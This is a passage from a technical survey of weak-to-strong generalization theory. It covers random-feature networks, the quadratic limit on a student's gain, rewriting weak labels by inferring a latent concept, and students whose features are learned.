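These models all keep their features fixed. Moniri and Hassani also analyze a small nonlinear network whose first layer changes during training. The target is the sum of an easy function of one direction in the input and a hard function of another. They compare this to conversing in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and grammar (easy to learn but specific to the task) as well as logical reasoning (hard to learn but useful for many tasks).

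"Easy" means that the function has a linear trend. For example, x₁ is easy and x₂² − 1 is hard, because the average of x₂(x₂² − 1) is zero for a Gaussian input. The first step of gradient descent mostly learns linear trends, so a supervisor that starts from random weights and takes one step on true labels aligns with the easy direction but not the hard one.

The theorem assumes that the student starts out aligned with the hard direction, supposedly from pretraining on other tasks. It shows that after one step on the supervisor's labels, the student is aligned with both directions. It gives no test error, so it doesn't prove that the student's predictions are better. Moniri and Hassani warn that longer training on the weak labels could make the student lose its alignment with the hard direction.

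## Random-feature networks, early stopping and the limit on gains

A student can also beat its supervisor just by being larger. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* for networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. Their models have no pretraining, and the true labels have no noise. They also proved that if the supervisor's squared error is E, the student's can't fall much below E². This limit also applies to many pretrained students.

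### Two networks that differ only in width

The supervisor has M units in its first layer. It trains on unlimited true labels until its output layer is the best possible, so all of its error comes from having too few units. The student has far more units, infinitely many in most of the theory, drawn from the same distribution as the supervisor's. Its output weights start at zero, and it trains on unlimited inputs labeled by the supervisor, using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps).

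From here on, L is the supervisor's mean squared error. The target has a mean square of 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

The gain comes from early stopping, as in the earlier example with a fast and a slow component. Here the components are the eigen-directions of the student's features, which are uncorrelated functions of the input that the student learns independently. By time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψ_k t) of the supervisor's component along direction k, where ψ_k is the speed at which it learns that direction. In a linear network, whose units output weighted sums of the inputs, the directions are the input coordinates, and the student learns each coordinate at a speed equal to its variance.

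The supervisor's errors fall mostly in the slow, low-variance directions when there are very many of them. Each of its units mixes all the coordinates at random, so when the supervisor combines units to approximate a target that depends on only a few coordinates, its output also depends slightly on all the others.

Suppose the target is a single coordinate with variance 1, and there are also 100,000 irrelevant coordinates with variance 0.001. By a formula from Oliveira and Paquette, a supervisor with about 890 units has an error of 0.10. It is the projection of the target onto the functions its units can express, so its mean square is 1 − L, or 0.90. Its component along the target is also 0.90. That leaves a mean square of 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 for the irrelevant coordinates. The student's error is then

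(1 − 0.9(1 − e^(−t)))² + 0.09(1 − e^(−0.001t))²

| Training time | Error from the target coordinate | Error from irrelevant coordinates | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

At time 10 the student has learned almost all of the supervisor's estimate of the target and almost none of its errors elsewhere. With more training it learns those errors too, and the gain disappears. No stopping time corrects the supervisor's underestimate of the target, 0.90 instead of 1, which leaves an error of 0.1², the square of the supervisor's error.

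Medvedev and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. Let ψ be the speed of the slowest direction in the target, ψ′ the speed of the fastest direction outside it, and E the mean square of the supervisor's output outside it. A student that stops at time T has

student error ≤ L − (1 − ψ′²T²)E + e^(−ψT)/(2 − e^(−ψT))

A large guaranteed gain requires ψT to be large and ψ′T to be small, so the target's directions must be learned clearly faster than the rest. In the example, the bound at time 10 is 0.01003, almost exactly the true error.

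### How large the gain can be

For linear networks, Medvedev and colleagues consider k important coordinates with variance 1 and N minor ones with variance N^(−2/3), with a supervisor that has N^(2/3) units. If the supervisor's error is L, then with probability at least 0.99 the student's error is at most of order kL², ignoring logarithms. Both errors go to zero as N grows. In another version the supervisor's error stays constant, but the bound on the student's error is 100L², which guarantees an improvement only if L is under 1%.

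ReLU networks are closer to the networks people use. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the eigen-directions are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. The student learns low degrees first. The theorem covers targets that are sums of a linear function and an even polynomial, because the ReLU function has no component of odd degree above 1.

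The student's error is then at most of order L/√M, again ignoring logarithms. For inputs with more than 200 dimensions, the supervisor's error L falls no faster than M^(−1.02) as its width M grows, so 1/√M is at most of order L^0.49 and the student's error is at most of order L^1.49. The bound in terms of L alone relies on Gaussian universality, the assumption that the errors would be the same if the features' coordinates were Gaussian with matching variances. The L/√M bound and the result for linear networks don't need this assumption.

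Medvedev and colleagues simulated ReLU networks with 32 input dimensions, using a student with 16,384 units and supervisors with 16 to 256. The student's error was about 1.18 × L^1.85. The fitted exponent was 1.90 with 64 dimensions and 1.55 with 16, where they suspect the student was too narrow. The exponent for linear networks was 2.03. The ReLU results suggest that an exponent of 1.49 is too pessimistic, although each fit covers only five or six supervisor sizes. The fits also use the best stopping time for each supervisor, and finding it requires comparing the student with the true target.

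PGR would hide the difference between these exponents. Whether the student's error is L^1.5 or L², PGR approaches 1 as L goes to zero.

### The quadratic limit

The lower bound relies on a property that Medvedev and colleagues call shrinkage optimality. A model has this property if multiplying all its outputs by a number between 0 and 1 can't bring it closer to its training labels. Gradient flow from zero always produces a student with this property, because each component of the student lies between zero and the supervisor's component, so shrinking the student moves it further from the supervisor.

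For a student s trained on the supervisor g, the property means that E[s(s − g)] ≤ 0. Completing the square turns this into

‖s − g/2‖ ≤ ‖g‖/2

So the student lies in a ball centered on g/2, whose diameter runs from the zero function to the supervisor. The distance from the target f to the nearest point of this ball is at least

‖f − g/2‖ − ‖g‖/2

Since L = ‖f − g‖² and ‖f‖ = 1, the first squared distance works out as ‖f − g/2‖² = (1 + L)/2 − ‖g‖²/4. The gap between the target and the ball therefore narrows as ‖g‖ grows. But the supervisor is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the target, which by the same reasoning means that ‖g‖² can't exceed E[fg], and hence can't exceed 1 − L. Substituting this largest value gives

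student error ≥ ((√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))/2)²

This matches the main theorem in Section 4 of the paper, which also gives the simpler bound ¾L².

| Supervisor error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The PGR column is calculated on the assumption that a student trained on true labels would have no error. For accurate supervisors, the limit is close to L², so the linear networks above come close to the best possible result. For poor supervisors, the limit leaves little room for improvement.

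Training a chain of students, each on the labels of the one before, doesn't remove the limit. Shrinkage-optimal students never have a larger mean square than their labels, so no student in the chain can have a mean square above 1 − L. Each student's distance from the target is therefore at least 1 − √(1 − L), and its error is the square of that distance. However long the chain is, the error is at least 0.0026 if the original supervisor's error is 0.1, and at least 0.47 if it is 0.9.

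### Which students the limit covers

The limit applies whatever features the two models have, including pretrained ones. It also covers ridge regression and any convex class that contains the zero function, provided training finds the best fit over the whole population. For example, the well-tuned supervisor of Moniri and Hassani's pretrained students has an error of 0.236, so no covered student can get below 0.047. The best student in their table reached 0.089. Even a student whose only feature is the target itself would have an error of L², or 0.056.

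The limit on gains does not apply to a student that starts from a good pretrained head. If the head already solves the task, the student can have zero error even with a useless supervisor. The same is true of a student whose penalty pulls it toward a pretrained model rather than toward zero. This exception could matter for language models, which can often do a task to some extent before any fine-tuning.

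The condition that the supervisor be shrinkage-optimal is easier to overlook. In the squared-loss example, with the target at (1, 0) and the supervisor at (1.6, 0.8), the supervisor's error is 1.00 and the student's is 0.36. The limit would require the student's error to be at least 1, but it doesn't apply because halving this supervisor's outputs would cut its error to 0.20. A supervisor that has fitted noise in a limited set of true labels can also have outputs that are too large. The limit therefore may not apply to many of the noisy supervisors in the finite-sample results, and a student's error might be far below the square of theirs.

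### Exact rates and the stopping time

In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette derived formulas for the errors in the same model, instead of bounds. Let a_k² be the target's mean square along direction k, so that these values add up to 1. The supervisor's width enters through a number ν, chosen so that the sum of ψ_k/(ψ_k + ν) over all directions equals M. Roughly speaking, the supervisor can represent directions with speeds above ν but not those below. Its error is

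L = Σ a_k² ν/(ψ_k + ν)

The student's error is the sum of two parts:

bias = Σ a_k² [(ν + ψ_k e^(−ψ_k t))/(ψ_k + ν)]²

variance = r(t) × Σ a_k² νψ_k/(ψ_k + ν)²

Here the randomness comes from the supervisor's first layer, not from noisy labels. The bias is the error of the average student over many draws of that layer, and it falls during training. The variance, which measures how much students differ between draws, grows because r(t) rises from 0 to 1 as the student learns the directions that contain the supervisor's random errors. At infinite training time, the bias and variance add up to L.

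These formulas give a shorter proof of a quadratic limit. Dropping the variance and the exponential leaves Σ a_k² [ν/(ψ_k + ν)]². This is an average of squares, so it is at least L², the square of the average.

For a ReLU network and a target made of harmonics of a single degree k₀, stopping training at a suitable time reaches this limit up to a constant factor. With d input dimensions and d^α supervisor units, the result requires α > k₀, while the corresponding bound from Medvedev and colleagues shows an improvement only when α > 2k₀. Oliveira and Paquette extend the result to other activation functions that have a component of the target's degree.

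The stopping time doesn't need to be precise. With a target of degree 2 and d⁷ units, the supervisor has error of order d^(−5). The table gives the order of the student's error, ignoring logarithms, if training stops just after the student learns a given degree.

| Last degree learned | Student error | In terms of L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No learning of the target |
| 2 | d^(−10) | L² |
| 4 | d^(−10) | L² |
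| 6 | d^(−7) | L^1.4 |
| 8 | d^(−5) | L |

Learning degree-k components takes time of order d^(k+1), so the range of stopping times that give a quadratic gain is very wide when d is large. The supervisor's errors are mostly near degree 7, the limit of what it can represent. A student that stops training well before it reaches that degree avoids nearly all of them.

Targets that mix several degrees are harder. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples in which the target is mostly degree 2, with a small degree-4 part.

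- With d³ supervisor units and a degree-4 part of order 1/d, the supervisor can't represent the small part. Its error is of order 1/d, and so is the best student's. Early stopping helps by a constant factor at most, because the student can't recover what its supervisor never learned.
- With d⁵ units and a degree-4 part of order d^(−5), the supervisor learns both parts and has an error of order d^(−3). A student that stops early misses the degree-4 part, at a cost of order d^(−5). One that trains long enough to learn it also picks up degree-4 errors of the same order, which come from the supervisor's imperfect fit to the main part. The best student error is therefore of order L^(5/3), not L².

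Some improvement is still guaranteed if the supervisor has enough units to learn every part of the target. Stopping training anywhere between the target's highest degree and the limit of the supervisor's capacity then reduces the error by a factor of at least order d^(α − k₀).

All of these ReLU results are theorems about the formulas. Oliveira and Paquette assume that the true errors approach the formulas' values as d grows, an assumption that includes Gaussian universality. Their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions follow the formulas closely for a degree-2 target. This agreement supports the assumption in the simplest case, but the mixed-target examples depend on small terms that are harder to check in such low dimensions.

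### Can weak labels improve a scaling law?

A quadratic gain doubles the exponent at which error falls as the supervisor gets wider. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, from March 2026, studies how error scales instead with the number of true labels, n. Both networks now have limited width and data, the true labels are noisy, and a ridge penalty replaces early stopping.

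Suppose direction k has variance k^(−2), and the target's mean square along it is proportional to k^(−3). A wide network with a given penalty learns roughly the first K directions. Missing the rest of the target adds error of order 1/K², and fitting noise in the n labels adds error of order K/n. The best K is about n^(1/3), which gives a total error of order n^(−2/3). With a million labels, the network should learn about 100 directions, and its error is of order 1/10,000.

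A supervisor with far too small a penalty fits about n directions. The noise it fits is then of order 1, so its error doesn't fall as n grows. A suitable penalty can limit a student trained on about n weak labels to the first n^(1/3) directions. The student then avoids most of the noise and achieves the n^(−2/3) rate, the best possible for any method on this kind of problem. This doesn't contradict the quadratic limit, because a supervisor that has fitted so much noise would improve if its outputs were shrunk.

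The improvement depends on the supervisor being badly tuned. If the supervisor has the best possible penalty and enough features, no student can improve on its exponent. Similarly, Moniri and Hassani found that a student can correct a supervisor whose penalty is too small.

The exponent can also improve when the true labels have no noise, because the student can reduce the error caused by the supervisor's limited width. This requires a sufficiently smooth target and a student wider than the supervisor. With a noisy supervisor and unlimited weak labels, the student instead has to be narrower, because only its width then limits how many directions it learns. A larger model therefore isn't always the better student, even in this simple setting.

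Ildiz and colleagues found that a student trained on weak labels has the same exponent as one trained on true labels. This doesn't conflict with the improved exponents, which are better than the supervisor's. In the 2026 analysis, too, the best exponent for any student is the same as the best for a network trained directly on the true labels.

The 2026 paper attributes the difference to regularization, which also matters. Under its formulas, when a student has more features than labels, interpolating the weak labels, as the student of Ildiz and colleagues does, leaves it with noise of the same order as its supervisor's. It also can't improve on the supervisor's exponent, so the positive result requires a penalty in this case.

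### Near-perfect classification from almost random labels

In Wu and Sahai's result, the student's accuracy approaches 100% as its supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%. This looks like a counterexample to the quadratic limit, under which a supervisor that has learned almost nothing can't produce a student with low error.

The limit doesn't formally apply to Wu and Sahai's student. It assumes that the student is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the supervisor's actual outputs, over the whole population. Their student learns from the signs of the supervisor's scores instead, and it fits a finite set of these yes-or-no labels exactly.

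But the two results would be compatible even if it did, because the limit concerns squared error, not accuracy. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, had already shown that a linear model can classify almost perfectly while its squared error approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. They also showed that, with enough features, minimizing squared loss or a standard classification loss gives exactly the same model, so the difference comes from the loss used to test the model rather than the one used to train it.

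In the earlier example, the supervisor's score has a correlation of 0.1 with the true feature, and its accuracy is 53%. When its outputs are scaled to minimize squared error, that error is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so the error of any student the limit covers must be at least 0.90. A student whose only feature is the true one would learn to output 0.01 times the target. Its squared error would be 0.98, which is above the limit, but the sign of its output would always be right.

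Similarly, under Wu and Sahai's condition that q + r > u, even a student trained on n^u true labels would learn only a share of the true feature that shrinks like n^(u−q−r). Its squared error therefore approaches 1, while its accuracy can approach 100%.

The limit mainly restricts the size of the student's outputs. A student covered by the limit can't have larger outputs, on average, than its supervisor, and a poor supervisor that is well scaled has small outputs. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that a student can't become near-perfect by learning from a supervisor that is barely better than chance. This holds for squared error but not for accuracy. In the example, multiplying the student's outputs by 100 would remove its error. Finding that factor would take a few true labels, because the weak labels don't determine it.

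## Weak supervision as transfer of a latent concept

The theories so far treat a task as a function with one right answer for each input. But a language model can answer the same question in many ways, and sometimes the supervisor only needs to show which kind of answer people want. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) built a theory for this case in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*. They argue that training directly on the supervisor's outputs passes on its mistakes, so the strong model should rewrite those outputs first.

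### The source, the target and the weak labels

In the main example, the goal is to make GPT-3.5 talk like a pirate without making it less accurate. The supervisor is Falcon-7B, a small open model instructed to answer as a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it gives a pirate greeting and the name John Wayne. The correct answer is Paul Newman, so the label has the intended persona but is factually wrong.

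Here the persona is the latent concept, a hidden variable written k. The framework describes each model as a mixture over concepts:

source: S(y | x) = Σₖ S(k | x) p(y | x, k)

target: T(y | x) = Σₖ T(k | x) p(y | x, k)

weak labels: W(y | x) = Σₖ T(k | x) p_w(y | x, k)

The source is the strong model before training. For prompt x, it adopts concept k with probability S(k | x) and then draws its answer y from p(y | x, k). The target has the same p(y | x, k) but different concept probabilities. The weak labels have the target's concept probabilities but worse answers.

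The learner can query the strong model and sees prompts with weak labels, but it never sees the target's answers or the concept behind any answer. To reach the target, it has to use the weak labels to choose the concept and the strong model to produce the answers. Burns and colleagues had expressed the same idea informally, saying that the supervisor need not teach new abilities, only elicit those the strong model already has.

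### Why direct training passes on mistakes

The formal result assumes two concepts and numerical answers. Under concept k, the strong model's answers are normally distributed with mean f_k(x) and variance τ². The target uses only concept 1. The supervisor's labels are the target's answers plus random noise, whose variance σ² is much larger than τ².

Direct training picks, separately for each prompt, the distribution of answers Q that maximizes

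−E[(label − Y)²] − 2η² KL(Q‖S)

where Y is an answer drawn from Q. The first term rewards answers close to the label. The second penalizes departures from the original model and stands in for the fact that fine-tuning usually runs for only a few epochs.

Compared with the original model, the best Q gives more weight to the concept whose answers lie closer to the label, which transfers the concept. It also moves the center of each concept from f_k to (1 − α)f_k + α × label, where α = τ²/(η² + τ²), which transfers the supervisor's mistakes. Weakening the penalty raises α and strengthens both effects.

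With δ for the distance between the two concepts' answers, the theorem states that the student's expected error on a prompt is at least

α²(τ² + σ²) + (1 − α)² r² δ²

where r is a lower bound on the weight that the wrong concept keeps. The error here is the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If α is near 1, the student copies the supervisor's noise. If α is near 0, it keeps its old concept weights. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that one problem or the other always limits direct training.

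That is right at the two extremes, but a moderate penalty can avoid most of both. Suppose we want a model to give temperatures in Celsius, and it currently uses Fahrenheit 90% of the time. For the temperature of a hot bath, its answers center on 40 in Celsius and 104 in Fahrenheit, with a standard deviation of 1. The supervisor always uses Celsius, but its errors have a standard deviation of 8. By the same measure, the supervisor's error is about 50.

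| α | Student error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,700 | Answers in Fahrenheit |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | A little of both |
| 0.5 | 16 | The supervisor's mistakes |
| 1 | 66 | The supervisor's mistakes |

At α = 0.05, a label of 55 moves the Celsius answers only from 40 to 40.75, but it nearly eliminates Fahrenheit. This is consistent with the theorem, whose lower bound there is only 0.16. So the theorem doesn't prove that direct training must fail, or even that the student can't beat its supervisor by a wide margin.

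A later version of the paper gives a firmer negative result, for linear regression with a systematically biased supervisor. In this setting, direct training produces a weighted average of the supervisor's coefficients and the strong model's original ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the errors in these two sets of coefficients never point in opposite directions, so no average of the two sets matches the target.

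Even so, a gain is possible. Let the target's weights be (1, 0, 0), the supervisor's (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the strong model's (0.5, 0.5, 0), an even mix of the right concept and a wrong one. The squared errors are 0.8 for the supervisor and 0.5 for the original strong model. An average with one-third of the weight on the supervisor has an error of 0.4, which is lower than either.

The misfit inequality relies on a student that can't express some of the supervisor's errors. The student in the two-concept model can produce any answer to any prompt, so it can copy every error, and only the penalty keeps it from doing so. It also fits each prompt separately, so it can't average out noise across prompts as Dong and colleagues' student does. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because they assume students with different amounts of freedom.

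Somerstep and colleagues give an example of the damage in a real model. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct". After fine-tuning on Falcon's answers in pirate-speak, it gave no rhymes and instead replied, in the same style, that it would instruct the user to come up with them.

### Rewriting the labels

The remedy is to use the supervisor's answers only as evidence about the concept. For each training prompt, the strong model receives several other prompts with their weak answers, followed by the training prompt with no answer. Its answer becomes the new label. Fine-tuning then uses the new labels, with no examples in the prompt. For the Billy the Kid question, GPT-3.5's rewritten label kept the pirate voice and named Paul Newman.

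The theory treats learning from examples in a prompt as Bayesian inference about the concept. Each example shifts the odds toward the concept that explains it better. The strong model then answers from its own distribution for that concept, which doesn't contain the supervisor's noise.

In the bath example, a supervisor's label of 55 is 15 away from the Celsius answer, 40, and 49 away from the Fahrenheit answer, 104. The log-odds shift toward Celsius by (49² − 15²)/2 = 1,088, which outweighs the initial preference for Fahrenheit, and the rewritten label is about 40. A label of 80 is closer to the Fahrenheit answer, so the log-odds shift toward Fahrenheit by 512. The rewritten label is then about 104, which increases the error from 40 to 64.

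Several examples protect against an occasional bad label. Four labels of 55 and one of 80 still favor Celsius by 3,840. But if the supervisor overstates every bath temperature by 40 degrees, more examples only make the strong model more certain of the wrong concept. It infers Celsius reliably only if the bias toward Fahrenheit is less than half the gap between the scales, which is 32 degrees for a bath. A prompt about a temperature of −40 can't show which scale the supervisor is using, because the two scales agree there.

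With n examples per prompt, the guarantee for unbiased noise is

student error ≤ 2τ² + δ² [e^(−n) + (w₂/w₁) e^(−Δ²n/(4(τ²+σ²))) + e^(−Δ²n/(16(τ²+σ²)))]

Here w₂/w₁ is the original odds of the wrong concept, and Δ² is the average squared gap between the concepts on the example prompts. The training penalty must also be very small. For ten examples like the bath, the bound is about 2.2, of which 2 comes from the natural spread of the strong model's answers. The guarantee assumes that the strong model does the Bayesian inference exactly.

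### Experiments from 2024

Somerstep and colleagues tested rewriting with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the strong model and Falcon-7B or Llama-2-7B as the supervisor. For the pirate task, the training set was 100 general questions, and each rewriting prompt contained five examples. They also tried infer-and-respond, in which the strong model describes the concept in a sentence and then answers each question according to that description. GPT-4 scored content and style from 1 to 10 on small versions of standard benchmarks. The table covers TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

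| Training labels | Supervisor | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | MMLU content | MMLU style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 8.81 | 1.01 | 8.99 | 1.03 |
| Weak labels | Llama | 6.77 | 9.50 | 7.62 | 1.05 |
| Weak labels | Falcon | 4.41 | 7.83 | 5.49 | 6.97 |
| Rewritten from examples | Llama | 8.74 | 9.40 | 8.97 | 1.03 |
| Rewritten from examples | Falcon | 8.66 | 7.72 | 9.09 | 1.02 |
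| Infer-and-respond | Llama | 8.16 | 9.66 | 8.51 | 8.11 |
| Infer-and-respond | Falcon | 8.29 | 9.67 | 8.14 | 7.46 |

On TruthfulQA, rewriting from examples kept nearly all of the original accuracy and transferred the persona about as well as direct training did. On MMLU, it did not transfer the persona. Somerstep and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference between the exam questions and the training questions. The failure can't be specific to rewriting, because direct training on Llama's labels also did not transfer the persona on MMLU. Infer-and-respond worked on both benchmarks, with a small loss in content.

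A second task was to explain science with analogies. Rewriting from examples scored 9.92 out of 10 for accuracy but only 2.36 for analogies, where direct training scored 9.28. Infer-and-respond scored 9.82 for accuracy and 9.86 for analogies. Concept and accuracy are hard to separate in this task because a good analogy depends on understanding the subject, whereas the theory assumes they are separable.

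These results show that weak labels can damage a strong model and that rewriting prevents much of the damage. They don't measure the student's gain over its supervisor, because the tables leave out the supervisors' scores. A student with a content score of 4.41 may still be more accurate than Falcon.

The third task shows how a strong model can infer the wrong concept from weak labels. The model was meant to write about women in male-dominated jobs, and the weak labels were biographies of real women with factual errors added. When Somerstep and colleagues asked the strong model to infer the values behind these labels, it inferred toxic ones, because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements. They then asked it instead to improve each biography individually. With this change, GPT-3.5's accuracy score was 9.03, compared with 7.80 after direct training, and 96% of its stories were about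 women.

Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover objective tasks such as mathematics. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) reports mixed results for in-context labels on such tasks. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, in-context labels led to 60.1% accuracy on grade-school word problems, compared with 45.0% for weak labels. With Mistral-7b, the choice of labels made almost no difference (66.6% and 66.7%). On a harder set of competition problems, Gemma's weak labels did slightly better than in-context labels, with 14.8% accuracy compared with 13.6%.

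Weak labels can also be filtered instead of rewritten. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate which of its labels are correct. In mathematics, general knowledge and chess puzzles, students trained on the trusted labels did nearly as well as those trained on true labels. This method addresses factual accuracy directly and doesn't require the strong model to infer a concept.

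### What rewriting leaves behind

In August 2025, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues asked in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* whether rewriting is the best possible approach. They keep the mixture of concepts but allow more general distributions of answers. The strong model also includes its own assumptions, which may be wrong, about what weak answers look like under each concept. They judge a method by whether it converges to the target as data accumulate, a much higher standard than outperforming the supervisor.

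Direct training does not meet this standard. In the paper's regression model, it converges to a weighted average of the original strong model and the supervisor, so its error comes from a weighted sum of the two models' biases. It reaches the target only if the weighted biases cancel. The bound in Proposition 3.1 omits this exception because it gives the bias terms the wrong weights.

Rewriting fails for a different reason. Each new label comes from the strong model's own answers, but the concept behind it may be wrong. If P(k | x, k′) is the probability that the strong model infers concept k when the true one is k′, the rewritten labels have concept weights

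q̂(k | x) = Σₖ′ T(k′ | x) P(k | x, k′)

If the model mistakes Celsius for Fahrenheit 5% of the time, then 5% of the rewritten labels are in Fahrenheit, however many prompts it rewrites. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee that the error from choosing the wrong concept vanishes, because that guarantee applies as the number of examples in each prompt grows, while the later analysis keeps that number fixed. In either case, a bias large enough to make the wrong concept more likely than the right one remains a problem.

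An ideal procedure would identify the concepts in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels, match each weak concept to its closest strong counterpart, and combine the supervisor's concept weights with the strong model's answers. In the bath example, it would sort the strong model's answers into two groups, find that the weak labels are closer to the group around 40, and train on that group instead of on the supervisor's numbers.

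Somerstep and colleagues (2025) prove that this procedure converges to the target if the data determine the concepts uniquely and each weak concept is closer to its own counterpart than to any other. Convergence can be very slow. In one of their regression examples, halving the error takes about 256 times as much data. They present the procedure as a benchmark, not a practical method for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

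They tried a rough version on the persona task, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model. They clustered the model's answers and fine-tuned it on the cluster most similar to the weak labels. Direct training reduced accuracy and rewriting transferred only part of the persona, while clustering avoided both problems. However, the test favors clustering because it assumes the strong model's answers already include both personas.

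In a second test, on grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5 did better with rewritten labels than with weak ones, but worse than with labels from GPT-4o. The gap between the rewritten labels and GPT-4o's is weak evidence for the theory. GPT-4o is more capable, so its labels may contain knowledge that GPT-3.5 lacked and that no choice of concept could have supplied.

### What the strong model must already contain

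Inference can only raise the weight of a concept that the strong model already has. If the model never learned to use Celsius, no number of weak examples will make it rewrite 55 as 40. The framework takes these concepts as given, whereas *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how gradient training brings out features from pretraining.

Some recent evidence suggests that language models have the kind of broad personas the theory requires. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured the same behavior on others. The rate on one topic closely predicted the rate on another, across models and training settings. Sycophancy spread almost completely, as if a single concept weight governed every topic. Unsafe advice usually spread less, especially when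 training changed only the last few layers. The framework lets concept weights vary by topic, but it does not model which layers are trained.

The strong model may also contain an unwanted concept. A 2025 GreaterWrong post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, points out that if the strong model's pretraining data include many of the weak model's outputs, it can easily learn to mimic the weak model. In the bath example, mimicry is a third concept, under which answers center on 40 with a standard deviation of about 8. The label of 55 is then about 10⁴⁷ times as likely under mimicry as under accurate Celsius, so Bayesian inference would choose mimicry. The rewritten labels would then contain the same kinds of mistakes as the originals.

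## Theories in which the student's features are learned or changed

Once full fine-tuning lets the features change, the functions the student can reach generally don't form a convex class, and training no longer leads to the same best fit from every starting point.

A network with one unit shows both changes. Suppose the student outputs (w·x)², where x is a vector of standard Gaussian inputs and w is a trainable vector of length 1. The student can output x₁² or x₂², but no choice of w gives their average. If the labels are (v·x)² for another vector v of length 1, the student's mean squared error on them is 4 − 4c², where c = w·v is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. When c is small, gradient descent increases it at a rate proportional to c. A student that starts perpendicular to v therefore never moves, even though it could fit the labels perfectly. If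 the square is replaced by a function with no linear or quadratic trend, c initially grows even more slowly, at a rate of order c² or c³.

### Hard features next to easy ones

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun study a student that starts from random weights. Each input has two patches with signals that depend on the class and a third with noise. An easy signal always looks the same for a given class. A hard signal comes in two versions, one the negative of the other, like a logo printed in black on white or in white on black. Some inputs contain only easy signals, some only hard ones, and some one of each.

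The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies one template to every patch and adds up the scores. If the template gives one version of a hard signal a positive score, it gives the other version a negative score of the same size, so the supervisor is right only half the time on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student applies many templates and keeps only the positive scores (the ReLU function), so different templates can recognize the two versions. Training changes the templates but not the output layer.

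The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so the hard signal appears with the right label. In the simulation by Oh and colleagues, 40% of inputs are easy-only, 30% are hard-only and 30% contain both. Out of a thousand inputs, the 300 mixed ones contain 300 hard signals, nearly all with the right label, and the 300 hard-only ones contain 600, half of them with the wrong label. Overall, about 600 hard signals appear with the right label and 300 with the wrong one. The supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%, close to the 85% expected if it guessed on the hard-only inputs and labeled the rest correctly.

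### Harmless overfitting and early stopping

When data are scarce, the student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, mostly by memorizing the noise patches. This is possible because noise patches in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. Whether it does any harm depends on the ratio

n p² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p is the share of mixed inputs, ‖ν‖ is the length of a hard signal, σ² is the noise variance and d is the dimension of a patch. The student's response to a hard signal grows in proportion to n p ‖ν‖². Its response to the noise in a new input is a sum of n random contributions, with a typical size of √n σ² √d. The ratio above is the square of the first quantity divided by the square of the second.

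If the ratio is large enough, the student is almost always right on new inputs despite having fitted the supervisor's mistakes. Xue and colleagues described the same kind of benign overfitting with fixed features. If the ratio is too small, the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. The supervisor's error is about 0.5 times that share, so this bound doesn't rule out the student beating the supervisor.

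In the simulation, d was 2,000. With 75 weak labels, the ratio was about 0.5, and the student ended up close to its supervisor. With 2,000 labels, the ratio was about 14, and the student did better than the supervisor. These runs illustrate the mechanism but don't meet the theorem's conditions, which require d to be larger than the square of the number of true labels, or 25 million here.

When data are abundant, the signals recur so often that the student learns them before it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point in training the student predicts the true label of every training input, so its misfit with the supervisor consists entirely of the supervisor's mistakes. With 20,000 weak labels, the student's test accuracy was nearly perfect at this stage, while its agreement with the weak labels was only about as high as the supervisor's accuracy.

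Further training undid the gain, and the student's final accuracy was often about the same as the supervisor's, or lower. Oh and colleagues do not prove this decline, but they suggest it happens because the logistic loss has the largest gradients on examples where the student disagrees with the label. Suppose the student's log-odds for the true class are 3 on every input with a hard signal. A wrong label then produces a gradient about 20 times as large as a right one does, so the 300 wrong labels outweigh the 600 right ones by about ten to one, and the student begins to unlearn the hard signals.

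Another experiment used a modified version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image contained two digits, which the models had to classify as even or odd. To create hard signals, the researchers dimmed digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their normal brightness.

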